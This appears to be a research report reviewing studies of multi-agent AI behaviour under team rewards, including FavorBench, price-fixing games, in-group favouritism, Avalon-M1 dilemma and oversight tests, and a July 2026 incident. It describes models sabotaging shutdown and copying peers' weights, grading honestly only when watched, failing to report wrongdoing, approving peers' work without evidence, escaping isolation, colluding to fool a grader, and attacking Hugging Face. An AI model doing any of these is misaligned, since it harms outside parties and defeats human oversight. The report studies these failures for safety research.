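Agents can harm outsiders without favouring a group, by helping whoever asks. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, October 2026) tested this with FavorBench, a set of small programming projects. In the paper's example, Alice needs a change to Bob's settings file. Under the rules, she must send the change to a reviewer, but the reviewer is unavailable. Bob has permission to edit the file, so he makes the change for her, and this breaks a service that belongs to Dave, who isn't there.

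Each pair of agents did two practice tasks with the reviewer available and ten more without. The agents had separate tasks and scores. One agent always needed help and the other never did, so the helper could not expect a favour in return. Some tasks were traps, in which the obvious change would break an absent team's service although a safe alternative would work just as well.

The table shows how often agents did favours, and what share of the favours on trap tasks harmed an absent team.

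| Model | Tasks with a favour, safe practice | Harmful share, safe practice | Tasks with a favour, trap practice | Harmful share, trap practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 70.2% | 49.7% | 67.2% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.4% | 70.3% | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43.2% | 75.2% | 34.0% | 42.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.0% | 0.0% | 29.2% | 1.4% |

Overall, 43.7% of the favours on trap tasks did harm. Claude did fewer favours than the other models and usually found the safe alternative. Practice with traps made the other three models less harmful, probably because it showed them that some changes affect other people.

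The agents' scores didn't count harm to absent teams, and by default nobody told the agents about that harm. They caused it through indifference or ignorance, as with the choice of plan B in the earlier example, so it doesn't show that they preferred each other to the absent team. Both agents also ran on the same model, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done as much for an agent from another company.

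Further tests with GPT-6 Luna show what encouraged the favours. In the standard version, the model did a favour on 86% of tasks. When Choudhury and colleagues told agents to send requests only to the reviewer, no agent asked a colleague directly, but helpers who saw the requests in a shared channel still did favours on 61% of tasks. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required ended the favours. Cutting the helper's time to four turns per task also ended them, but adding an instruction to help brought the rate back up to 87%.

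Two measures also reduced the harm without ending the help. On trap tasks alone, 43.9% of favours did harm at first. A penalty for harming absent teams reduced this to 24.1%, but agents also helped less. When agents instead received reports that traced each failure to the change that caused it, the harmful share fell to 20.7% and favours became more common. Many of these agents seem to harm outsiders because they don't know about the damage.

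### Sellers who agree on a price

In the pricing game from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperated at buyers' expense even though each worked for its own profit. Three to eight agents, all paying the same wholesale price, sold goods in a Bertrand game, in which sellers compete by setting prices.

Suppose three sellers each pay 10 per item, and there are 30 customers who each buy one item from the cheapest seller. If all three charge 16, each sells to ten customers and makes 60. A seller that drops its price to 15 gets all 30 customers and makes 150. The others then have to cut their prices too, which pushes the price towards 10. If the sellers agree to stay at 16, the customers together pay 180 more than they would at cost.

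When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had openly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they watched a public board of listings and matched each other's prices to the penny.

Anthropic links this to the agents' similarity, since copies of one model tend to make the same choices and competition depends on some agent acting differently. But similar agents don't always cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, similar agents all defected at the same time and lowered their own scores. In another Anthropic experiment, copies of one model with conflicting tasks sabotaged each other.

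The game shows that sellers don't need a team reward to fix prices. Sellers who meet repeatedly can each gain from an agreement, and the buyers lose because they have no part in it. A team reward would presumably make price-fixing easier, because it would remove the temptation to undercut a partner.

### How models treat other models

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, November 2026) measured how considerate five models were towards other models. It defines "welfare regard" as a disposition to consider, for another being's own sake, how one's actions could benefit or harm it. The seven test settings included a manager whose subagent receives abusive comments, and a worker who can give up places in a computing queue so that another agent can finish its job.

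Averaged across the settings, Claude Opus 4.8 was considerate in 38% of cases, compared with 27–32% for the other models. Claude and Gemini were more considerate towards models from their own family, but Grok was less considerate towards other Grok models.

In one setting, the researchers changed a peer's label and its actual model separately. Claude gave resources 51% of the time to a GPT model labelled as Claude, but only 15% of the time to a Claude model labelled as GPT. Only the label had a clear effect. Claude rated both as equally capable, so it wasn't simply favouring the peer it thought more capable.

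Claude rarely mentioned the peer's label in its explanations. When the peer had a Claude label, it explained giving resources as efficient in 76% of cases. When it acted selfishly towards peers with other labels, it usually said it had to focus on its own task. A person who read only these explanations would probably miss the bias.

Such favouritism could affect people too. Cassel and colleagues imagine a lender whose agent gives some customers less credit because they are represented by GPT agents rather than Claude agents.

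Claude showed a bias towards other Claude models in five of the seven settings, although the gap in one of them disappeared when the researchers repeated the test. The experiment doesn't show why Claude has this bias. It might identify with other Claude models, or it might trust them more because it expects them to reason as it does. Its kindness towards a model may not reflect concern for that model's welfare, since general helpfulness or an aversion to hostile language could produce the same behaviour.

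### Models that protect their peers

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues, tested eight models on ordinary tasks whose outcome could lead to another model's shutdown. The instructions only described past dealings between the two models and never asked one to protect the other. All eight sometimes did so anyway, by introducing errors into their answers, disabling the shutdown process or trying to copy the other model's weights elsewhere. They did this more often for peers that had been cooperative, in up to 99% of cases, but also for some that they recognized as uncooperative.

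Song explained the set-up to Fortune in April 2026. According to the magazine's article *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), the models learned about the relationship from documents in their working environment. In some cases, they graded a peer accurately when they thought people were watching but tampered with its scores when they thought nobody was.

Critics disputed what this meant. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*, John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai said the result was unsurprising in systems trained on human data, since people tend to protect one another. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute objected to describing models in human terms when they may just be "doing weird things". Others thought the models might have recognized that the test was artificial. Potter replied that the researchers had named an outcome and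 never claimed the models were motivated to protect their peers.

The replication *Peer Preservation in LLMs* kept the history of past dealings the same but replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Four models protected the AI no more strongly than the human. This counts against the idea that models side with machines against people. They may instead be lenient towards anyone they have dealt with who faces a serious loss.

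An operator who uses one model to check another's work still loses an honest, independent check if the model is lenient, whether its motive is loyalty to AI, pity or imitation of human stories. But the replication changes the likely explanation and therefore the remedy, since hiding from the model that its peer is an AI might not help.

### How to isolate the effect of team reward

Of these experiments, only Radke and colleagues' varied a team reward and measured how agents treated other teams. It gives a theoretical reason to expect favouritism, but its agents often didn't develop it. The studies of labels, personas and model families found favouritism, but they tested models as their developers had released them, without varying a team reward. FavorBench and the pricing game show that harm to outsiders doesn't require favouritism.

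Team reward is also an unlikely source of the basic bias because GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which both trusted similar peers more, came out in 2024, before the methods for training teams of language models described in this report. Human text is a more plausible source. The cause is less clear for models from 2026. Kimi K2.5, for example, was one of the eight that protected their peers, and its training had rewarded a lead agent for making good use of subagents. But the other seven models also protected their peers, and rewarding delegation is different from rewarding a model for saving a peer from shutdown.

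To separate these causes, a developer could start with one model and train three copies on the same group tasks. One would be rewarded for its own results, one for its team's average result, and one for the average result of everyone affected, including outsiders. All three would need the same partners, messages and amount of training. Otherwise, a difference between them might come from time spent with teammates rather than the reward. The developer would then measure favouritism in the original model and in each copy.

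Suppose the original model gives its own side 2 points more than the other side. After training, the gap is 2.5 points for the copy with individual reward and 4.5 for the copy with team reward. The team reward's own contribution is

(4.5 − 2) − (2.5 − 2) = 2 points.

If the developer tested only the team-trained copy, they would find a gap of 4.5 points and attribute all of it to the reward. If both trained copies had a gap of 4.5, group work in general would be the likelier cause. If the copy trained on everyone's results had a gap near zero, the developer would know that the problem came from leaving outsiders out of the reward.

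To avoid the weaknesses of the earlier studies, the tests should make agents give up something to help others and should vary labels and behaviour separately, as already suggested. Testers should also report what share of the given points goes to each side, so that an agent that gives little to everyone isn't mistaken for a fair one. The agents should begin with empty logs, because Chen's results show that a few rounds of observed behaviour can create favouritism or reverse it. Recipients should include people, parties whose identity is uncertain, and bystanders who can't give anything back. Zarov and colleagues have tried an allocation game between groups on Avalon-M1, but a single game can't cover all of these cases.

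Repeating the training with different starting models would also help. Claude Opus 5.5 hardly favours its own side even after watching others do so, while Claude Haiku 4.5 readily favours its own. If team reward increased favouritism only in models like Haiku, it would be strengthening an existing bias. Small agents trained from scratch, without human text, could test whether team reward can also create one. If team reward made these agents turn against outsiders even where their team gained nothing by it, human text could not be the explanation.

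## What changes in a language model trained on a collective reward?

Avalon-M1, from November 2026, is the closest thing yet to a direct test. Zarov and colleagues, at the company General Reasoning, trained a language model on a plain team reward, saved versions of it along the way, and put those versions through social dilemmas and simulated safety crises. During training, offers of help to teammates rose, spending against a rival team fell, and reports to humans fell in two of three scenarios. Throughout, the agents almost always refused to do harmful things themselves. The experiment can't show that the team reward caused these changes, because it had no matching model trained alone.

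### One signal for every agent

The model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate 38,374 examples from another language model. It then went through 200 steps of reinforcement learning on 147 sets of tasks, including software projects, scientific research and sports betting. About 80% of the attempts used a team, and the rest used a single agent.

In a team, a lead agent called the CEO reads the task, hires up to eight specialists and gives each a role, such as data engineer. All run on the same weights, so they differ only in their instructions and in what they have read. They post on a message board and share files, and each can read any teammate's full working record.

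An attempt's score is the sum of the rewards that all its agents collect. The main adjustments to this score are penalties for faulty tool calls and for hiring fewer specialists than the task allows. The training method compares the score with those of other attempts at the same task. If the average is 50 points and one team earns 70, training makes everything its members wrote slightly more likely, including the messages of a specialist whose work nobody used.

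Each attempt also has a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training. Only points earned before the limit count, so a message is worth sending only if it helps the team earn more points in the time left. Despite the crude reward signal, the model's average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%.

### Help for teammates

The share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from about 10% at the start of training to close to 60% by the end. In one software project, a specialist worked out what was blocking the next step, posted its findings and offered either to write the missing part or to hand it over. Later offers were often more specific. In a betting task, a specialist saw that the shared folder still contained no model, so it asked the teammate building one about its progress and offered to help.

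Longer runs explain some of this increase, since the average run grew from 1.3 to 2.5 hours. But if the hourly rate of offers had stayed the same, the share would have risen from 10% to only about 18%. The share of teams with at least one peer review also rose, from 40% to 67%, and some reviews were valuable. One verifier recalculated a colleague's optical design and found that it failed every optical requirement.

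All this helped copies of the same model earn a shared reward. The dilemma games are more informative about behavior toward outsiders, because those games had no team reward.

### Cooperation in the dilemma games

Zarov and colleagues tested ten versions of the model, taken from steps 50 to 200 of training, and ran each game 30 times with each version.

| Game and measure | Step 50 | In between | Step 200 |
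|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods: share of tokens contributed | 49% | 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 | 51% |
| Public goods with punishment | 94–97% | 94–97% | 94–97% |
| Stag hunt: agents choosing stag | 98% | Falling | 56% |
| Two teams: tokens spent against the other side | 56% | About 2% at steps 150–165 | 10–12% |
| Trapped crew: unnecessary deaths per run | 0.73 | 0.03–0.30 from step 150 | 0.20 |

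In a public goods game, each player can keep its tokens or put them into a pool, which grows and is then shared equally. With eight players and a pool that doubles, each token contributed gives the group 2 tokens but returns only 0.25 to the contributor. A player trying to maximize the group's total would therefore contribute everything in every round, whatever the others did.

Avalon's agents played differently. Every version began generously, but from step 150 onwards, in 71% of runs nobody contributed in the final round, compared with 23% at step 100. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed near the maximum throughout. In the game without punishment, a tester who compared only steps 50 and 200 would have found no change, and one who stopped at step 100 would have concluded that team training makes agents generous.

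In the stag hunt, at least six of the eight agents had to choose stag for the hunt to succeed, while hare guaranteed 4 tokens. Groups at step 50 succeeded in an average of 2.97 of three rounds, and groups at the end of training in 1.47. The agents talked more about safety, but not more about their own interests. After a failed hunt, one agent reasoned that only four players had chosen stag, that six were needed, and that hare was "the safe play". The agents lacked confidence in their partners, even though those partners were copies of the same model.

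The failures also seem to have clustered. Hunts succeeded 49% of the time, but only about 24% would have succeeded if each agent had independently chosen stag 56% of the time. This suggests that some groups kept hunting stag while others gave up together.

The agents did better in a fishing game. At every stage, they asked for between 1.00 and 1.06 times the sustainable catch, and the stock never collapsed. This test was easier because the instructions stated the sustainable quota.

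In the game most relevant to outsiders, eight agents played in two teams. Unlike in the minimal-group task, agents could keep their tokens. They could also give them to their own team, spend them against the other team or pay them into a pool that benefited all eight. Spending against the other team fell from 56% to about 2%, then rose to 10–12%. Agents instead kept more for themselves (47–58%, up from 20%) and gave more to their own teams. The shared pool never received more than 1%. The agents had moved from hostility towards indifference, and there is no sign that their growing helpfulness to teammates turned into concern for the other team.

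In the last game, eight crew members were trapped underwater with too little air, and two had to leave and die so that the other six could survive until rescue. Some agents sacrificed themselves at every stage of training, and fewer died needlessly as training went on. When the crew drew lots, those chosen complied 61% of the time at step 50 and 77% at step 170. But at step 200, the lottery failed in two of 30 runs. Most of the agents drawn refused to go, nobody else volunteered, and six or seven of the crew were still aboard when the air ran out.

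Zarov and colleagues conclude that training made the model's cooperation more conditional, rather than making the model simply selfish or simply collective-minded. Cooperation held up where somebody enforced it or where it benefited the model within the episode, but weakened where it depended on trust. The theory of team reward does not predict this, since agents that share every point have no reason to make cooperation conditional. The model may have learned to pursue whatever score the current task described, which in the dilemma games was an individual score.

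### Refusing harm without reporting it

Three further scenarios tested how teams behave toward human overseers. In the first, agents could take control away from a human committee, or could report concerns to an independent inspector. In the second, engineers stood to lose a bonus if they refused to sign a falsified safety report on a product that could catch fire, and they could alert the regulator. The third, modelled on the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, put agents in an evaluation with tasks they couldn't solve. Other agents, playing a role assigned by the researchers, pressed the agents being tested to join a cyberattack. The agents being tested could warn the evaluations team.

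| Scenario | Agents that did the harmful act | Reporting at step 50 | Lowest reporting | Reporting at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | None of 2,400 | 100% of runs | At most 7%, from step 100 | At most 7% |
| Falsified safety report | At most 1% of engineers | 68% of engineers | 36–38%, at steps 165–170 | 53% |
| Cyberattack | None | 77% of runs | 0% | 0% |

Almost all agents refused. In the control scenario, between 88% and 98% considered taking control before deciding against it, but reporting fell almost immediately and stayed low. If only one agent filed a report in each of the few runs that still had one, fewer than 1% of agents reported anything. In the cyberattack scenario, the share of runs with a report fell to 20% by step 100 and to between 0% and 3% from step 150.

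In the cyberattack scenario, the agents still noticed the problem long after they had almost stopped alerting the evaluations team. At least one agent considered sending an alert in 97–100% of runs up to step 180, and the figure fell to 70% only at the end. At step 170, one agent told its colleagues that the plan broke the rules and said, "I will not be taking part". A refusal like this keeps one agent out of the attack, but the others continue and the humans remain uninformed.

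Zarov and colleagues call this pattern insularity, a team's tendency to keep problems to itself. They suggest it arises because nothing in training rewarded agents for telling anyone outside the team. The time limit may make this worse, since writing a report leaves an agent less time for work that earns points. The falsified report is harder to explain this way. Reporting to the regulator climbed back to 68% by step 190 under the same kind of reward and with no new incentive to report, so longer training on a team reward does not automatically make agents insular.

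### Other possible causes

Chance alone can't explain the largest declines. With 30 runs, a result of 100% is compatible with a true rate of 89% or more, and a result of 7% with a true rate between about 2% and 21%. Smaller changes are less certain, and even a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. But these ranges cover only repeated tests of one model from one training run. A second training run might have gone differently, which is a serious worry because contributions in one game rose from 49% to 81% and then fell to 31%.

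Zarov and colleagues measured benchmark scores before reinforcement learning began, but the earliest version they tested in the games and oversight scenarios had already been trained for 50 steps. The original model might have reported less than the version at step 50, in which case early training raised reporting and later training lowered it. It is also unknown whether training led the model to spend 56% against the other team or the model already tended to spend that way.

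The researchers also didn't train a single agent on the same tasks with the same computing power, saying they couldn't afford to. Such a run would show whether the declines come from sharing a reward or from reinforcement learning in general. Earlier work they cite found that single agents also report wrongdoing less often when tasks are more complex and when they have other ways to respond.

Two features of the training suggest more specific alternative explanations. For some long tasks, such as trading, the researchers used an objective that trained agents to avoid large losses. An agent that has learned such caution might well choose the guaranteed hare, with or without a team. The tasks also contained loopholes. Sixty of the environments revealed part of the reference answer to the agents, and the researchers made 305 repairs during the run. They cite evidence that models that learn to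 exploit loopholes in coding tasks can later misbehave more widely. Neither explanation has been tested on Avalon.

The oversight scenarios were simulations, which agents may treat differently from real events. In the cyberattack scenario, the agents urging the attack ran on the step 150 version for most of the tests and on the version under test for the last three. The switch can't explain the main result, because reporting had nearly vanished before it.

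Cooperation can decline without a team reward. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of small models at three stages of training: the original text predictor, the version trained on demonstrations, and the version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played social dilemmas for 200 rounds. In a public goods game with a high return, where agents could see up to 40 past rounds, the original models contributed 59.8% of the time, the second-stage models 43.2% and the third-stage models 42.2%. In six games with two choices, showing agents 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the original models, 8 in the second stage and 11 in the third.

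Most of that extra decline was already present after training on demonstrations. The comparison shows that a fall in cooperation can have causes other than a team reward. It doesn't explain what happened between steps 50 and 200, because Avalon had finished training on demonstrations before its first test.

### When one agent pays and another benefits

Economists speak of moral hazard in teams when effort requires personal sacrifice, is hard to observe, and mostly benefits others. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turned this into a game. Two agents each choose from several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only each agent's partner can find out which, and to do so the partner must pay a fee and give up a task of its own worth 0.35 points. If the partner passes on the warning and both agents choose correctly, the team earns a bonus.

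In the version that isolates the incentive, the bonus is worth 1 point and the agents divide it. An agent with a share α gains from helping only if

α > 0.35 + fee.

When the fee is 0.10, helping earns a bonus of 1 point but takes 0.45 points from the helper. An agent that receives 40% of the bonus gets 0.40 points, so it loses 0.05 by helping, although the team as a whole gains 0.55. The table shows how often three models helped when helping would lose them 0.05 points, leave them even or earn them 0.05.

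| Model | Small loss | Break-even | Small gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 68.9% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the decisions where it stood to lose, although it understood the payoffs perfectly. Its explanations sometimes mentioned protecting the other agent from an unsafe choice. Opus helped in 46.3% of such decisions, more than its behaviour near the break-even point would suggest. A model can evidently understand an incentive without following it. Generosity was not stable either. When Fable played the full game without scripted partners, it paid for information in 55.6% of cases when there was no fee and in 5.6% when the fee was 0.15, and its team never succeeded.

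A team reward that averages its members' rewards solves this problem inside the team, because teammates share both the losses and the gains. Each agent in the example would gain half of 0.55. But it gives agents no incentive to issue a warning that benefits only outsiders, such as a report to a regulator, because the team loses reward and gains none. Malenfant didn't test this case, but it would give the insularity hypothesis a simple economic basis.

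Rewarding a result can also suppress the behaviour that the result was supposed to require. Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite the instructions of another model, Muse Spark 1.1, to raise the game's score. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of cases in which agents paid for information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the practice games, the unsafe option always had the highest advertised value, and the new instructions relied on this pattern. Breaking the pattern cut success to 12.5%, and reversing it cut success to zero.

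To fix this, agents practised on pairs of situations that looked identical but had different unsafe options, so they could no longer succeed by guessing from appearances. They then kept asking for information under all three patterns. These changes affected only the instructions, not the models' weights, but training with a team reward could also let agents succeed by guessing.

### Paying for useful information

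Developers can instead reward the steps that make a team work. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, compared this approach with rewarding the final result alone. Their agents had to find the best of four options in a table of ratings, of which each agent saw only a part. A program calculated how probable the correct option was, given what each agent knew, and added up the team's uncertainty:

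Φ = −Σ log₂ P(correct option | what agent i knows).

A message is rewarded for how much it lowers Φ. If it raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, each becomes one bit less uncertain, so the message is worth two bits. Repeating what everyone knows earns nothing. A statement must also be true and supported by what the speaker has seen, and inventing a rating brings a penalty. The program scores questions by how much a truthful answer would help, and separate rewards encourage agents to use what they are told.

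The researchers trained three small models in each way and tested them on seven unfamiliar group tasks. The table gives the average change per task, in percentage points.

| Model | Reward for the team's result | Rewards for useful information |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +1.6 | +4.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.2 | +3.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.4 | +4.0 |

Every model improved on all seven tasks when trained with information rewards, but some skills got worse when the reward depended only on the result. Qwen3-4B, for instance, fell from 46.2% to 41.9% on a test of answering questions under peer influence. This fits the earlier comparison by Wu and colleagues, in which a shared reward made subagents' reports less useful.

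The margins are modest, and scores on several tasks varied by a few points between runs. In conversations from three of the tasks, agents trained with information rewards ignored teammates' input less often, but they withheld information about as often as before training (in 18.7% of conversations, compared with 18.5%). The results show that training on a reward for the outcome alone transfers weakly to new kinds of teamwork, at least in small models. Chen and colleagues still built each team from copies of one model, so the results don't show how either kind of agent would treat a stranger.

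### Approving work without evidence

A shared result can also make agents' checks on one another unreliable. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two agents each complete a task and then judge the other's work, ten times in a row. The rules allow an agent to accept the work only after reading its partner's complete work log. But the logs are thousands of characters long, and in the main version of the game an agent can send only about 1,000 characters. The partner therefore never sees the complete log, and the honest verdict is always to reject.

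Both agents receive the same score, 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct. If a partner's work is correct with probability p, accepting it unseen earns 10p on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). Blind approval therefore scores higher whenever p is above 1/2. In this game agents got about 87% of their tasks right, so approving unseen work earned about 8.7 points and rejecting it, as the rule required, earned about 1.3.

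A penalty for approving bad work helps less than one might expect. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 1, and wrongly accepting bad work costs a further λ. Blind approval still pays if

p > (2 + λ) / (4 + λ).

The more reliable the partner, the larger the extra penalty needed to make anyone check. The penalty has to exceed about 11 points when the partner is 87% reliable, 36 points at 95%, and 196 points at 99%.

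The agents learned on their own to approve without seeing the raw log, with no change to their weights. None did so in the first round. After being told several times that an honest rejection was wrong, one wrote in its private notes, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". In Qwen3.6-27B, the model the researchers later trained, both agents approved without the log in 65.0% of rounds.

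Luo and colleagues then trained the model with a reward that depends on evidence. Without the log, rejecting earns 0 points and accepting loses 1, whether or not the work was good. With the log, a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Mutual blind approval fell from 65.0% to 1.0% of rounds, and the agents did their own tasks about as well as before. They received the misleading feedback more often than before because they rejected more.

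The effect held when the trained agent's partner was untrained and approved freely. The trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in its place. The partner's behaviour hardly changed. This is one of the few results in which a trained language model keeps to a standard with an unfamiliar partner that doesn't share it, although the partner was an earlier version of the same model.

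Trained agents still approved without a verified copy of the log in 33.0% of verdicts, down from 47.5%, when the channel was wide enough to send the whole log. In most of these cases, though, they had received a complete log in another format or nearly all of it. The method also needs a rule defining what counts as evidence and a check that the agents can't tamper with, and Avalon's peer reviews had neither. Its reviewers shared in the final score, so a careless approval lowered their reward only when the task's grader caught the mistake.

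## Did training to collaborate contribute to the July 2026 Hugging Face incident?

OpenAI believes it did. The agents were supposed to work alone but found one another and cooperated, which the company attributes to training in which agents work together. But OpenAI has not disclosed whether that training used a team reward, so the incident is much better evidence about collaboration than about how developers should reward it.

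OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents to test its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks. About 1,200 of them got past their isolation and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports these figures. Two of the investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

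Many of the tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Within hours the agents found a shortcut to the answers, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they got them. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the grader, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. As with plan B in the earlier example, the harm to an outsider was a by-product, although many of the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task.

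### From a collaboration tool to unsanctioned contact

OpenAI trains its models to use a collaboration tool, which lets a model launch a few subagents, divide the work and exchange information. Working together helps in those tasks, and OpenAI believes the models generalized from this and began to look for collaborators even without the tool. In rare cases during training, agents working on separate tasks came across signs of each other and started to trade information, and training then reinforced the behaviour.

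OpenAI also reviewed one of the training runs that produced the research model. As training went on, the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply. This fits the idea that training reinforced useful exchanges. It is weaker evidence that the collaboration tool started them, because OpenAI reports no comparison with a similar model trained without the tool.

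Individual reward could have reinforced some of these exchanges. Suppose agent A knows the answer to question 12 and needs the answer to question 19, while agent B knows 19 and needs 12. If they swap answers, each solves one more question and earns more reward. In OpenAI's example of a typical message, an agent proposes almost exactly this trade. Gifts are harder to explain by individual reward, because the giver spends effort and earns nothing. In the number-sharing experiment by Jha and colleagues, agents with individual rewards increasingly held back their numbers for this reason. We therefore need to know whether the agents in July helped each other without getting anything in return.

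### Agents that gave up their own score

In a number of cases, agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help the group learn more about the grader. A coordinating agent appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little of their computing budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs.

One agent promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours. It went ahead after another agent told it that its score was already lost and that the result would save "hundreds". A third agent still had a large budget when others urged it to sacrifice its run. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

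That remark shows the main problem with calling these acts sacrifices. Many of the agents had seen answers obtained through the shortcut and believed the grader would fail them whatever they did next. An agent in that position gives up little by helping, so even a slight preference for helping would be enough to make it help.

Other cases are harder to dismiss. Some agents arranged for the group to receive information about the grader after submitting their own answers, when their runs would be over and they could no longer use it. One noted that this was "not useful to us", but did it anyway. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra, one of the investigators, describes an agent whose task was possible to solve properly. It did so, then confirmed to the others that their shortcut produced the same answer.

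Wijk and colleagues also used a language model to classify why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. The table shows six of their seven categories, and an agent could be in more than one.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared resources or credentials | 66 |
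| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group, or returning a favour | 21 |

At least 18 of the 21 agents that wanted to help also wanted something from the grader, so altruism was rarely the only motive for the attack. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. They also relied for much of their analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, which they found tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about.

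### Could a shared reward have selected for sacrifice?

In September 2026, commentators online proposed that OpenAI had trained groups of agents on the sum of their rewards, and that this had taught the agents to sacrifice their own scores. They compared it to kin selection. Suppose an animal dies to save four relatives, each of which has a 50% chance of carrying the same gene. Its death destroys one copy of the gene but saves two on average, so a gene that promotes this behaviour can spread.

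In the proposed training, the model's weights are analogous to the gene. Suppose five agents each have a 20% chance of solving their own task, and every agent receives 1 point for each task that anyone solves. If they all work alone, each can expect 5 × 0.2 = 1 point. If one agent instead abandons its task to find a clue that raises the other four agents' chances to 50%, each agent, including the one thatабandoned its task, can expect 4 × 0.5 = 2 points. Training would therefore reinforce the choice to help. Under individual rewards, the helper's expected score would fall from 0.2 to zero, so training would discourage that choice.

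Rewards don't have to be fully shared for an agent to gain from sacrificing its own result. In the earlier formula, where τ is the weight on the team average, the agent that gives up receives 0.4τ on average instead of 0.2, so it gains from the sacrifice once τ passes 0.5. Sharing the same model weights is not enough, though. If each agent is rewarded only for its own result, training penalizes the helper's low score even when its copies benefit.

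The agents had no shared reward in July, and the test was an evaluation, so its scores were not supposed to be used for training. The hypothesis is that the agents acted on a habit from earlier training. This would explain why they helped when they had nothing to gain, and why Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding.

The biggest weakness of this explanation is that OpenAI has not said how it rewards agents that train together. It also withheld some details of the research model's training from the investigators' report. Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that public information shows only the training of subagents. A subagent that works on part of another agent's task may have no score of its own to lose, so training it on the lead agent's result could teach it to be useful without teaching it to give up a reward.

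The agents also seem to have cared more about their own scores than a full team reward would suggest. The agent that first proposed the reporting experiments withdrew from a more ambitious experiment minutes before submitting its answer. It put the possible benefit at under 5% and the risk to its own task at perhaps more than 20%. More than 50 agents had joined the group within hours of its start. If the agent had valued each of their scores as highly as its own, even a 1% chance of helping 50 of them would have been worth half a task, which is more than the roughly one-fifth of a task it was risking.

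A small test in the essay *Liquid intelligence* also counts against the hypothesis. In a public goods game, GPT-5.6 Sol was only slightly more willing to cooperate with copies of itself than GPT-4.1-nano, a much older model, was. Malenfant's experiment is further evidence against the hypothesis, since Sol never helped its partner when helping meant a small loss. But Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the incident. Public goods games are also a poor way to detect team training, because Avalon-M1's contributions rose and then fell while its team reward stayed the same.

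### Explanations that need no team reward

Obedience could account for much of the cooperation. Subagents often have to follow instructions without knowing how those instructions serve the whole task. A model trained to do this might follow any instruction it finds in its surroundings. In July, one coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that stopped because it thought the next step was unauthorized. Another agent then wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as permission and continued.

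But this obedience was selective. The agents' original instructions were to solve each task in one particular way, and they went to great lengths to avoid doing so. Agents also came up with some of the first risky experiments themselves, so obedience better explains why the recruits took part than why the first volunteers did.

OpenAI also blames reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the designers did not intend. Its training had rewarded models for persistence and sometimes for cheating, and many of them then faced tasks in ExploitGym that they could not solve honestly. A general way to fool the grader would have helped all of them, so they had a selfish reason to work together. This is probably the best explanation of the attack as a whole, but it does not explain why an agent that had solved its own task would stop to help the others.

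Perhaps the models tend to go along with whoever is present. *Liquid intelligence* rejects a related idea, that training on human values had made the agents altruistic, because their concern did not extend to the people running OpenAI. That is a good argument against general kindness, but it is less persuasive against a habit of going along with others, because only other agents were present. FavorBench's helpers behaved similarly when they did favours for a colleague and broke an absent team's service.

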